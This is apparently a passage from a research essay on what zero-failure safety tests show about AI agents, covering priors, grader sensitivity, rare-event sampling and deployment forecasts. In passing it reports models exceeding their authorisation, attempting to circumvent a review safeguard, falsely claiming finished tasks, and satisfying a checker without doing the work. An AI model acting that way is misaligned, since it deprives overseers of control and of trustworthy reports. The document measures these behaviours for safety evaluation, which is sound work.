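If the prior matters this much, a developer who wants to ship can look for one that produces a passing result. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, makes this objection to the FDA's plans in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Researchers often call a prior "weakly informative", but the term has no standard definition, and Greenland has reviewed studies in which a prior with this label pushed the results heavily towards one outcome. He also doubts that guardrails will prevent this, because the agency has made exceptions to its own guidelines before.

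In its draft, the FDA asks companies to fix and justify the prior before the trial, to list the evidence they left out and explain why, and to report the results under other reasonable priors. It also suggests expressing the prior as a number of patients. Counting runs the same way in the running example shows that the earlier releases, at full weight, supply 95 percent of the runs behind any statement about release 21.

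Reporting several priors is useful because no prior is favourable for every purpose. Giving the earlier runs a tenth of their weight makes it harder to claim that the rate is tolerable, but it also loosens the predictive band, so that it would take three events in 500 runs to trigger an investigation and six to trigger a block. A developer could use full weight for the claim about the rate and a tenth for the band, and get the more lenient result in both cases. Both calculations should use the same weight unless someone can explain the difference.

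Salako and Muhammad (2025) offer stronger protection in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the rate lies in a certain range, then calculates the worst result among all priors consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another.

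Their approach suits the 500-run band well. Suppose the developer will commit only to even odds that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance of at least one event in the next 500 is 6.2 percent under the least favourable prior, and the chance of two or more is 0.23 percent under the prior least favourable for that case. The rule of investigating at one event and blocking at two therefore hardly depends on the prior, provided that the runs are independent and the earlier releases count in full. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can change such results considerably. If only release 20's 500 runs counted, the uniform prior would give a 50 percent chance of at least one event and a 25 percent chance of at least two, and the developer would have no reason to investigate before the fifth event.

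## The view that the test should be changed until it records events

After 20 clean releases, the developer in the running example cannot say which was safest. If the rate of wrong deletions doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the chance of a clean 500-run test would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. A metric that is zero either way can't be used to rank releases, spot a trend or tell whether a new safeguard works, and raising its threshold from zero events to one or two doesn't change that. Some developers would therefore focus on making the test more sensitive.

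If a changed test recorded wrong deletions in 5 percent of runs, a standard significance test with 500 runs per release would have an 85 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 10 percent. Laboratories did something similar when they replaced assays that could not detect troponin in most healthy people's blood. More runs of the old test would also help, but below the boundary that Kaur calculated, no practical number of runs is enough.

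### Planting known events

A test can record zero because the grader overlooks events. Checking ordinary runs by hand rarely reveals this, because they contain hardly any events to overlook. The developer can instead insert wrong deletions into the logs of finished runs, mix these logs with untouched ones, and measure the share of inserted deletions that the grader flags. This share is the grader's sensitivity, s.

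If an event occurs in a run with probability p and the grader catches a fraction s of events, the grader flags a run with probability sp. When it flags none of n runs, solving (1 − sp)^n = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound of p ≈ 3/(sn). For a grader that catches 80 percent of events, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, or from 0.60 to 0.75 percent for 500 runs.

The grader's sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 40 of 50 planted events, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on its sensitivity is 68 percent, and the bound becomes 4.4/n. Each limit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the combined statement holds with at least 90 percent confidence. Even if the grader catches all of 59 planted events, the lower limit on its sensitivity is only just above 95 percent.

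In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automatic gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as grader noted a suspected bug in 125. These notes did not affect the result, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A developer should therefore send planted events through the whole chain, from the log to the release decision, not only the grader.

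Planted events also have to resemble real ones. The coffee agent's grader did better on errors visible in a single reply than on errors visible only across several turns. A file agent's grader may catch a bare delete command but miss the same command inside a script the agent wrote 20 steps earlier. A developer who plants only bare commands will overestimate the grader's sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent data. Planted events are one source of such data, and the developer knows the right answer for each. They help only if the gate catches some of them, because 3/(sn) has no upper limit if s could be zero. Human review is less certain, because reviewers miss things too. When two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations, one flagged 15 as defective and the other nine, with only eight in common.

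### False alarms

Making a grader more sensitive may also make it flag clean runs. If it flags 0.1 percent of them, the chance of at least one false event in 500 clean runs is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 percent.

In the running example, the baseline makes a false-alarm rate that high very unlikely, because at that rate 10,000 runs would pass without a flag only about once in 22,000 times. A new grader has no such record, but the developer can create one by running the new grader over the stored logs of the 20 earlier releases. This would also show whether the old grader missed any deletions.

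Epidemiologists correct for both kinds of error with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to graders that are language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Specificity is the share of clean runs that the grader leaves unflagged. Release 21 had one flag in 500 runs, a raw rate of 0.2 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, the corrected rate is 0.125 percent. When there are no flags, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it cannot replace the upper bound.

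The formula also works poorly for rare events. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled. Showing that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean cases, none of them flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used only 94 dissimilar pairs to test a grader that judged whether items from different reviews were similar. The grader was right on 91 of them, and the study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2 percent. A grader for file deletions with that specificity would flag about 16 of every 500 clean runs.

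A weak grader makes the correction noisy as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work from epidemiology in which the corrected estimate had a larger average error than the uncorrected one. The standard error is inversely proportional to the formula's denominator, so it is five times as large for a grader that catches 20 percent of events and raises no false alarms. When flags are rare, the developer can read the flagged logs instead.

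### Counting milder precursors

The developer can also count a less serious event that happens more often. For the file agent, this could be issuing a command to delete something outside the task's folder, then cancelling it before it takes effect. If this happens in 2 percent of runs, a test of 500 runs records about ten cases, and a release with 30 is noticeably worse.

Counting precursors does not by itself tighten the bound on wrong deletions. If precursors occur in 2 percent of runs, the 10,000 baseline runs contain 200 of them. None led to a deletion, so the upper bound on the share of precursors that do is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. Multiplying that by the 2 percent precursor rate gives 0.03 percent, the same bound the developer already had.

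The developer gains something only by starting new runs at the precursor, as in the milestone tests of the Gemini models. If 3,000 runs that begin with such a command all end without a deletion, fewer than 0.1 percent of such runs go wrong, and the overall rate of wrong deletions is below about 1 in 50,000 runs. Ordinary testing would take 150,000 clean runs to show this. The calculation assumes that every wrong deletion passes through the precursor and that the prepared situations are realistic.

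A precursor may also become rarer while the event becomes more common. Suppose the developer counts how often the agent asks for confirmation before deleting a file outside the task's folder. A release that stops asking will look better on this metric and delete more of these files.

Even a direct measure of severity can be a poor early signal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story. For one opening, it did so about once in 80,000 attempts. Their method pauses stories partway, sorts them into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, however few stories it contains. It then weights the results so that the estimate is right on average. When they grouped unfinished stories by how toxic the text already was, the method was less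 efficient than plain sampling, presumably because many stories that would turn toxic showed little sign of it in their opening words. It became about twice as efficient as plain sampling when they grouped stories by the model's internal activity first and by toxicity score later.

### Testing in harder conditions

Another way to record events is to make mistakes more likely. The developer could fill the disk, give two folders nearly identical names and ask vaguely for "a clean-up". If the agent then deletes the wrong file in 5 percent of runs, the developer can compare releases and see whether a safeguard helps.

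The 5 percent applies only to the hard situations in the test, so the rate in use depends partly on how often those situations occur. If they make up one real run in 1,000, they cause one wrong deletion in 20,000 runs, but if they make up one run in ten, they cause one in 200. Ordinary situations add wrong deletions that the hard test does not measure. OpenAI has compared hard prompts with production traffic, and the results are relevant to whether a zero in testing predicts a zero in use.

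When the developer knows how common each situation is in use, they can estimate the rate in use from the hard test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmarks on which models almost never fail. Its method learns which inputs a model tends to get wrong, tests those more often, and gives their results proportionally less weight. For models with error rates between about 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the standard error was about 1 percent of the estimate. This works because the benchmark defines how often each input should occur. Few developers know how often each situation occurs in their users' messy folders.

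### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A prompt that passed its test may still have, say, a 1 in 5,000 chance of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

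They first estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the largest probability, Q, grows with the number of prompts, n. In theory and in their data, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest-risk prompts. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in about 32,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4.5, a reduction of a quarter. Each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by another quarter, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about once in 2,400 attempts and the worst of 100,000 about once in 340.

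Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten was 86 percent when 900 test prompts were used to forecast a deployment of 90,000.

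In most of these tests, the behaviour was one particular harmful sentence, whose probability can be computed directly from the model. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its forecasts of whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases.

The method assumes that test prompts and user prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues prefer this assumption in some cases to a deliberate search for failures, which can find cases too rare ever to occur in use and miss others. But if every prompt in the file-deletion test has an observed failure rate of zero, there is no curve to fit, and the developer first needs a way to measure very small probabilities.

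### Importance sampling

One way to measure them is to test a modified model that fails more often and then correct for the modification. Suppose an agent given a certain request deletes a wrong file once in 10,000 runs, through either of two mistakes. It can confuse two folders with similar names, or it can repeat a failed command in the wrong place. The developer modifies the agent so that both mistakes become 2,000 times as common, and counts each deletion as 1/2,000 of an event. In 500 runs, the modified agent deletes about 100 wrong files, which gives

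100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001,

the correct rate. The standard error is about 9 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would take about 1.25 million runs to match it.

A real modification rarely affects all mistakes equally. The last two columns of the table show an uneven one.

| Mistake | Original rate | Even: new rate | Even: weight | Uneven: new rate | Uneven: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
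| Confused folders | 0.002% | 4% | 1/2,000 | 20% | 1/10,000 |
| Repeated command | 0.008% | 16% | 1/2,000 | 0.04% | 1/5 |

With the uneven modification, the method is right on average, but a single test can be badly wrong. A set of 500 runs has an 82 percent chance of containing no repeated commands. The roughly 100 folder mistakes then give an estimated rate of 0.002 percent, a fifth of the true rate, and the estimate looks precise because these mistakes all carry the same weight. One repeated command would raise the estimate to 0.042 percent, more than four times the true rate.

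Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often five open-weight models give rare harmful replies. In plain tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely reply, but 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. To make harmful replies more common, they shifted each model's internal activity, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

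That comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples used as a reference contain only one event on average. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) chose simpler events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by another method, such as whether a given word appears in the output. They trained the modified model to produce the event while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of estimates using 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

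Training the modified model took another 38,400 samples per event. This was worthwhile for very rare events, where the method needed hundreds of times less computing than plain sampling. It needed more computing than plain sampling for combinations of three words that occurred more than once in about 12,000 outputs. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can pass the usual check even when a whole route to the event is missing, as in the uneven example.

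Rare-event methods can return zeros too. For the story opening that leads to a toxic ending once in 80,000 attempts, plain sampling of 14,336 stories finds nothing 84 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues report that the method of Angell and colleagues found nothing in 11 percent of repeated tests, while the best version of Liu and colleagues' own method found nothing in 3 percent. Estimates from both methods varied by more than the true value.

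Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model, so a developer can still use the old samples after changing the definition of an event, for example to include overwritten files. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition until the event was nearly seven times as common, two methods that had steered towards the narrower event gave estimates about 60 percent too low. Estimates from three versions of their own method were within about 2 percent of the correct value.

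An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They therefore estimated the risk for many wordings and used 30 percent of them to predict the worst cases among the rest, much as Jones and colleagues had proposed.

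These methods are harder still to apply to agents. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of one), so small differences between the two models build up over a long run. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens, while a file agent may write thousands. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work. Both methods need access to the model's parameters, which a company that builds its agent on another firm's model may not have.

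### Guaranteed lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. It treats a model's possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, with a known probability on each branch. An algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total is the lower bound, and it can only grow as the search continues. For example, if an agent picks the wrong folder with probability 1 in 1,000 and then deletes a file there without asking with probability 1 in 100, the rate of wrong deletions is at least 1 in 100,000.

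Unlike a confidence limit, this bound has no 5 percent chance of being wrong, but it can be very low. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, plain sampling found no harmful replies and gave a two-sided upper limit of 4.9 percent, while the tree search gave a lower bound of 6 in 10 million. The upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower bound, and the true rate could lie anywhere between them.

The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts. In three of the four experiments, a reply was counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the bound applies to the appearance of those words. If the grader is accurate, though, any lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce the behaviour. That would settle whether 20 clean releases were unable to delete the wrong files or avoided it by chance.

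### Estimates without access to the weights

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from prompts and replies alone. The method sends the model 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that drew the most severe replies, creates variations of those prompts and again keeps the most severe 10%. It repeats this until enough replies reach the target severity, multiplying the estimated probability by 0.1 at each step.

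Their main test was for runaway reply length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top tenth of replies to the first prompts had at least 878 tokens. The cut-off for the top tenth then rose to 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate from 3,700 prompts is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. GPT-5.4 reached the target about once in 76 prompts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the models used different reasoning settings and a safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts to Claude.

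The prompts were 40-token strings drawn with the help of a small second model, and they did not resemble what users write. Replacing that model changed the estimated rate of endless repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in use. Four of their estimates agreed with plain sampling, but they have not validated their estimates for much rarer events.

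The method also needs a graded scale, such as length. A wrong deletion either happens or does not, so if all 1,000 first runs of the file agent score zero, there is no top tenth to keep. To supply the lower steps of the scale, the developer would need a precursor that leads towards wrong deletions.

### Which results can set a threshold

A result can be compared with a tolerable rate only if it measures the event itself and reflects how often each situation occurs in use. Most of the results above fail one of these two conditions.

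| Result | Use for a threshold | Use for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean result corrected for the grader's sensitivity | Yes, if the runs resemble use | Weak while counts are zero |
| Precursor rate | Only with a measured link to the event | Yes, while that link stays the same |
| Rate in hard conditions | Only if the developer knows how common they are in use | Yes, on the same test |
| Extrapolation | Only with prompts from use and a margin of at least ten | Only for large differences |
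| Importance sampling | Only with prompts from use and evidence that no major route is missing | Yes, on the same prompts |
| Guaranteed lower bound | Can justify a block, never a pass | No, because the search may miss more in one model |
| Tail estimate from random prompts | No | Yes, with the same prompt generator and settings |

A developer can still set a percentile band on a hard test or a precursor, since the values now vary, but the band would show only whether a release is unusual.

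Changing the test also makes the old baseline useless, because 20 zeros on the easy version don't show what score is normal on the hard one. The developer also has to run some earlier releases on the new test, starting with release 20, which would be used if release 21 were rejected.

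## The view that the metric should be reported and not enforced

A developer who has just rebuilt the file-deletion test has no past results on it, and one who keeps the old test has only seen zero events in 20 releases. Neither has the data to set a threshold that separates good releases from bad ones. Some developers would therefore report the metric without enforcing it for now, and leave the decision on release 21 to people who have seen its one event.

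### What a weak gate does

A gate is useful only if it separates good releases from bad ones. Suppose a fifth of releases delete a wrong file once in 1,000 runs, which is unacceptable, and the rest do so once in 10,000 runs, which is fine. A gate that blocks any release that deletes a wrong file in 500 test runs would sort 100 releases as follows.

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad releases | 8 | 12 |
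| 80 good releases | 4 | 76 |

Twelve of the 20 bad releases pass. The chance that a release is bad was 20 percent before the test and is still 14 percent after a pass. Someone who hears only that the release passed its file-deletion gate will probably assume the chance is much lower.

One in three releases that fail the gate is good, and the team behind it can truthfully object that the limit came from the size of the test, not from a decision about harm. The easiest concession is to allow one event, but that would pass 18 of the 20 bad releases along with nearly all the good ones.

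A report shows the same 12 releases with an event, without these side effects, and a person can read the logs. The logs might show that the agent ignored a clear instruction or that the test gave two folders the same name, but the gate treats both cases the same way. However, the gate stops eight bad releases without anyone having to notice and act on a report.

### Shadow mode in ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes how a threshold can move from reporting to enforcement. The system of the same name controls AI agents that arrange hospital care, for example by sending a patient's papers to nursing facilities. The agent proposes each step, and a separate rule-based checker approves it, returns it for revision, vetoes it or refers it to a person.

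The checker's adjustable thresholds start in shadow mode, in which the system records every verdict but doesn't act on it. One of them, the minimum confidence at which the software accepts its own reading of a free-text note, starts at 0.9. After a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit, clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample with extra cases near the threshold. The task's owner weighs false alarms against misses, picks a value and records the reason. The threshold takes effect only after a review. It returns to shadow mode if, for example, staff override the checker too often, and it must be recalibrated when the rules or the underlying model change.

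A bench test of ClinGuard shows why it can be better to delay enforcement. Wu and colleagues ran 674 transactions based on old hospital records, and the checker approved none of them, partly because the records lacked a screening form that the rules require. If the checker had been controlling live work, it would have stopped everything. ClinGuard is still a proof of concept and has not yet been tried on hospital wards.

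Waiting helps less when events are rare. If wrong deletions occur in 1 in 10,000 runs of the file agent, another 300 runs would have only a 3 percent chance of including one. Another ClinGuard rule is more useful here because it tests a check on chosen cases before the check may block anything. The check has to catch the cases it should catch, pass those it should pass, and abstain on those it cannot resolve. Planted deletions could serve as the cases to catch.

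Shadow mode also protects patients, because the agent's proposals have no effect while the threshold is unproven. A report-only metric does not protect the users of a released agent in this way. A closer equivalent would be to run release 21 alongside release 20 on real tasks and record which files release 21 would have deleted, without letting it delete any.

### Six failures against one

Sometimes a result is worrying but too uncertain to support a verdict. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models give better answers when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady they are. Human raters also checked 360 cases for safety failures, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait until tomorrow.

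The models failed in 6 of 72 cases when they received the description together with instructions for adapting to it, and in 1 of 72 when they received neither. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.116. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report these numbers, call the result "hypothesis-generating", and do not claim that the instructions make the models more or less safe.

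Enforcing the metric would have required a pass-or-fail rule. A rule against statistically significant deteriorations would have passed the instructions, and a rule against even one event would have blocked the models both with and without them. The published counts are more useful because another researcher can use them to plan a better test. If the true rates were 6 in 72 and 1 in 72, a test with about 150 to 180 cases on each side would have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues did not make such a calculation before their own test.

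GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in 90 cases. The table also gives the two-sided interval, 0 to 4.02 percent, so readers can see that the test does not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 30.

### Zeros in the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had prompted OpenAI to test whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that "GPT‑6 Astra did this in 0% of cases", but did not give the number of cases or an upper bound beside the figure.

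The missing number of test cases hardly matters for comparing the two models, because if Astra behaved like Sol, even a ten-case test would show no events only about once in 700 attempts. But the estimate of Astra's own rate depends heavily on it. The upper bound is 5.8 percent after 50 cases with no events and 0.60 percent after 500. The "0%" may also be rounded, since four events in 1,000 cases would round to 0%.

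A second zero comes from the model's system card, the developer's description of its safety tests. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account, the card covers a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra "made no attempts to circumvent Codex’s Auto-Review safeguard", compared with 5 percent for Sol. If the zero applies to all 54,000 tasks, the upper bound on Astra's rate of attempts is about 1 in 18,000. Futurum's wording allows that reading, but 5 percent of 54,000 would mean 2,700 attempts by Sol, so both figures may instead refer to a smaller group, such as tasks in which the safeguard intervened, which the wording also allows. If that group had 200 tasks, the bound would be 1.5 percent.

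OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss. This is the behaviour closest to the running example, and OpenAI gives no counts in that sentence. None of these statements makes a zero the condition for release. In its account of the preparations, OpenAI writes that the release "required stronger protections" against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions. Those are safeguards, so the zeros seem to have been reported as evidence and not used to decide the release.

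### Fewer than one predicted infection

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not calculate a hospital's standardised infection ratio when the count is too small to judge. The ratio, which the CDC uses to compare hospitals, is the number of infections observed divided by the number predicted from national data, adjusted for factors such as the type of hospital and its number of intensive-care beds. Jones and Lien (2025), in *Introduction to the NHSN 2022 Baseline Models and Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)*, a training webinar for hospitals, confirm that the rule still applies when the predicted number is below 1.0. The report then leaves the ratio, its p-value and its interval blank. The hospital can combine data over a longer period until the predicted number reaches 1.0, or track its own infection rate internally.

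The CDC describes this as a minimum precision criterion that prevents imprecise and extreme ratios. A hospital with 0.2 predicted infections, for example, would score 0 if it had no infections and 5 if it had one. The CDC applies the same limit to its ratio for hospitals' use of devices such as catheters.

The limit is so low that a zero just above it is weak evidence about quality. An average hospital with 1.0 predicted infections will have none 37 percent of the time. The *N.C. HAI 2025 Q3 Report* (2026), from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), treats such results cautiously, listing a hospital with no *C. difficile* infections and 1.9 predicted as the "Same" as the national experience. An average hospital with 1.9 predicted would have none 15 percent of the time. That chance drops to 5 percent only at about 3.0 predicted infections, as the rule of three implies.

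Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses the CDC's limit when it adjusts hospital payments. Quality Reporting Center (2025) explains that an infection measure in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing programme requires one predicted infection, not one observed infection. If the rule required an observed infection, a hospital that did well enough to have none would drop out of the measure.

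Medicare also has a programme that penalises hospitals for conditions patients acquire there. The California Hospital Association explains that an infection measure with fewer than 1.0 predicted infections receives no score in this programme, and the hospital's total then depends on its other measures. According to *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, each measure counts for 16.7 percent of the total if a hospital has scores on all six, 20 percent if it has five, and 100 percent if it has only one. The quarter of hospitals with the worst totals lose 1 percent of their payments. A hospital therefore gets no credit for an unscored measure, and its other results count for more.

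A developer cannot predict deletions the way the CDC predicts infections, because the CDC's national data contain infections and the file agent's baseline contains no deletions. Even at the pooled upper bound of 0.03 percent, the expected number of deletions in 500 runs is only 0.15. The developer can instead calculate the expected number from the tolerable rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number in 500 runs is 0.05, and the new release would need 10,000 runs to reach the CDC's minimum of 1.0. A test of 500 runs would be too small to score for any tolerable rate below 1 in 500.

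The CDC also limits when it reports percentiles. Its *2021 National and State HAI Progress Report* gives them only where at least 20 facilities had 1.0 or more predicted infections. When the agency replaced its 2015 baseline with one from 2022, it removed percentiles from hospitals' reports until it had national results under the new baseline, according to its *Implementation Guide and Change Log* (2024).

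The new baseline went through something like a shadow period. By June 2025, hospitals could see their *C. difficile* ratios under the new baseline for internal use, while Medicare still used the old one. They could first preview the figures meant for the public in August 2026, as Quality Reporting Center's *2022 Baseline HAI Measure Results Now Available in Preview Data* (2026) announced.

### What to put in the report

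A useful report lets readers redo the calculation and judge whether the result applies to them. The example below shows what a report for release 21 might look like. The details about the grader and the test are invented.

| Item | Entry for release 21 |
|---|---|
| Events | 1, confirmed by a person, with a link to the log |
| Runs | 500, each with a different prompt |
| Upper bound | 0.95%, or 1.4% after allowing for missed events |
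| Detection floor | 0.60%, or 0.88% after allowing for missed events |
| Grader | Version 3, which caught 40 of 50 planted deletions |
| Test conditions | Agent can delete files without asking; artificial home folder |
| Changes since release 20 | New file-search tool; same prompts and grader |

Counts such as "0 of 500" should come first, because "0%" could be a small nonzero rate rounded down. The detection floor is most useful after a clean result. The second figure in both rows uses the lower limit on the grader's sensitivity, 68 percent, so the adjusted upper bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

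The report should give the grader's version because a better grader can make an unchanged agent look worse. When the grader changes, the report should also include the new version's result for release 20. Test conditions can also change the result. OpenAI noted that it tested Sol without production safeguards, so readers know that 48 percent is not the rate users would have seen.

The list of changes helps readers decide how much weight to give the earlier record. The report can state that record separately as "no events in 10,000 runs of releases 1 to 20."

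### Owners, triggers and dates

The main objection is that people ignore metrics that are not enforced, especially just before a deadline. Even careful authors can produce a ranking that leaves safety out. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues compared four models by how much their answers improved when the description of the user was correct instead of mismatched. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the two models that came out ahead, but it also had the most safety failures, 8 in 90. The paper warns about this, but someone who looked only at the ranking would not know about the failures.

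Supporters of reporting answer that a report-only metric needs a named owner. ClinGuard rejects any set of rules that lacks an accountable owner and a way to refer problems to a person. For the file agent, the owner would read the log of every event and sign the report before anyone decides on the release.

The owner also needs a written trigger for a formal review, to avoid arguments about whether a result is bad enough. One option is to hold a review whenever the latest three releases have two or more events between them. With 500 runs per release and a true rate that stayed at 1 in 10,000, this rule would trigger a review about once in 190 releases, whereas a single-event gate would block about one release in 20. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the rule would take about five releases on average to trigger a review. The rule is meant to detect lasting changes without reacting to every isolated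 event. ClinGuard uses a more elaborate method, a cumulative sum, for the same purpose.

A long run of good results can also trigger a review. ClinGuard calls for one if the checker starts approving everything even though the rules haven't changed recently, since the agent may have learned to satisfy the checker without doing the work properly. After 20 clean releases, the owner of the file-deletion metric could plant some deletions to check whether the test still detects them.

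The report-only status needs an end date, for example after 10,000 runs on the new test or after six months, whichever comes first. The metric's owner then has to propose a threshold, change the test or give written reasons for another period of reporting. Without a date, a developer can keep calling the evidence insufficient for years.

A developer can also require that the metric be reported without enforcing a threshold on its value. CMS (2026) describes a "pay-for-reporting" programme in which hospitals that fail to submit quality data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase. In the penalty programme for hospital-acquired conditions, a hospital that fails to submit infection data gets the worst possible score for that measure, so it can't improve its score by withholding data. A developer could similarly refuse to ship any release with an incomplete report, a rule that doesn't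 require an estimate of the event rate.

Waiting for the trigger still allows more wrong deletions. Suppose the agent's rate of wrong deletions rises to 1 in 1,000 runs, the developer ships a release every month, and users perform a million runs a month. If the owner acts only on the trigger, the agent will delete about 4,300 wrong files before the review, compared with about 1,500 before a single-event gate first blocks a release. If users can restore the files from a recycle bin, the extra deletions may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false blocks. If the files are users' only copies, the developer would need another safeguard in the meantime, such as having a person confirm each deletion.

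## Whether a zero in testing predicts a zero in use

The five views disagree partly because they differ on how much a clean test shows about deployment. Finding out requires measuring the same behaviour before and after a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, across successive versions of GPT-5.

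### Replaying conversations with a new model

The forecast of GPT-5.4's behaviour used conversations that people had had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, each cut off after a randomly chosen user message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply. A run here is one reply, whether in testing or in use. A grader, itself a GPT-5 model, checked each reply for the 20 behaviours, and the forecast for each behaviour was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, the same grader checked GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

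Eleven of the behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as extremist propaganda. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model has not done.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, without account details or other identifying information. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and chats with attached files, so the main results do not cover agents that work on users' files. The team fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but revised them once after the release. It reconstructed the forecasts for the older models afterwards.

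Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two forecasts that require fewer resources. The first is the rate of each behaviour in the previous model. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are conversations selected from real traffic because earlier models had handled them badly.

### Extremism

Four successive models produced no extremist content on the hard prompts, but their rates in use were above zero and changed.

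| Model | Failures on hard prompts | Simulated rate per 100,000 replies | Rate in use per 100,000 replies | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | – | 0.1 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 2.0 | up 17.9-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 | down 2.5-fold |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 | up 5.6-fold |
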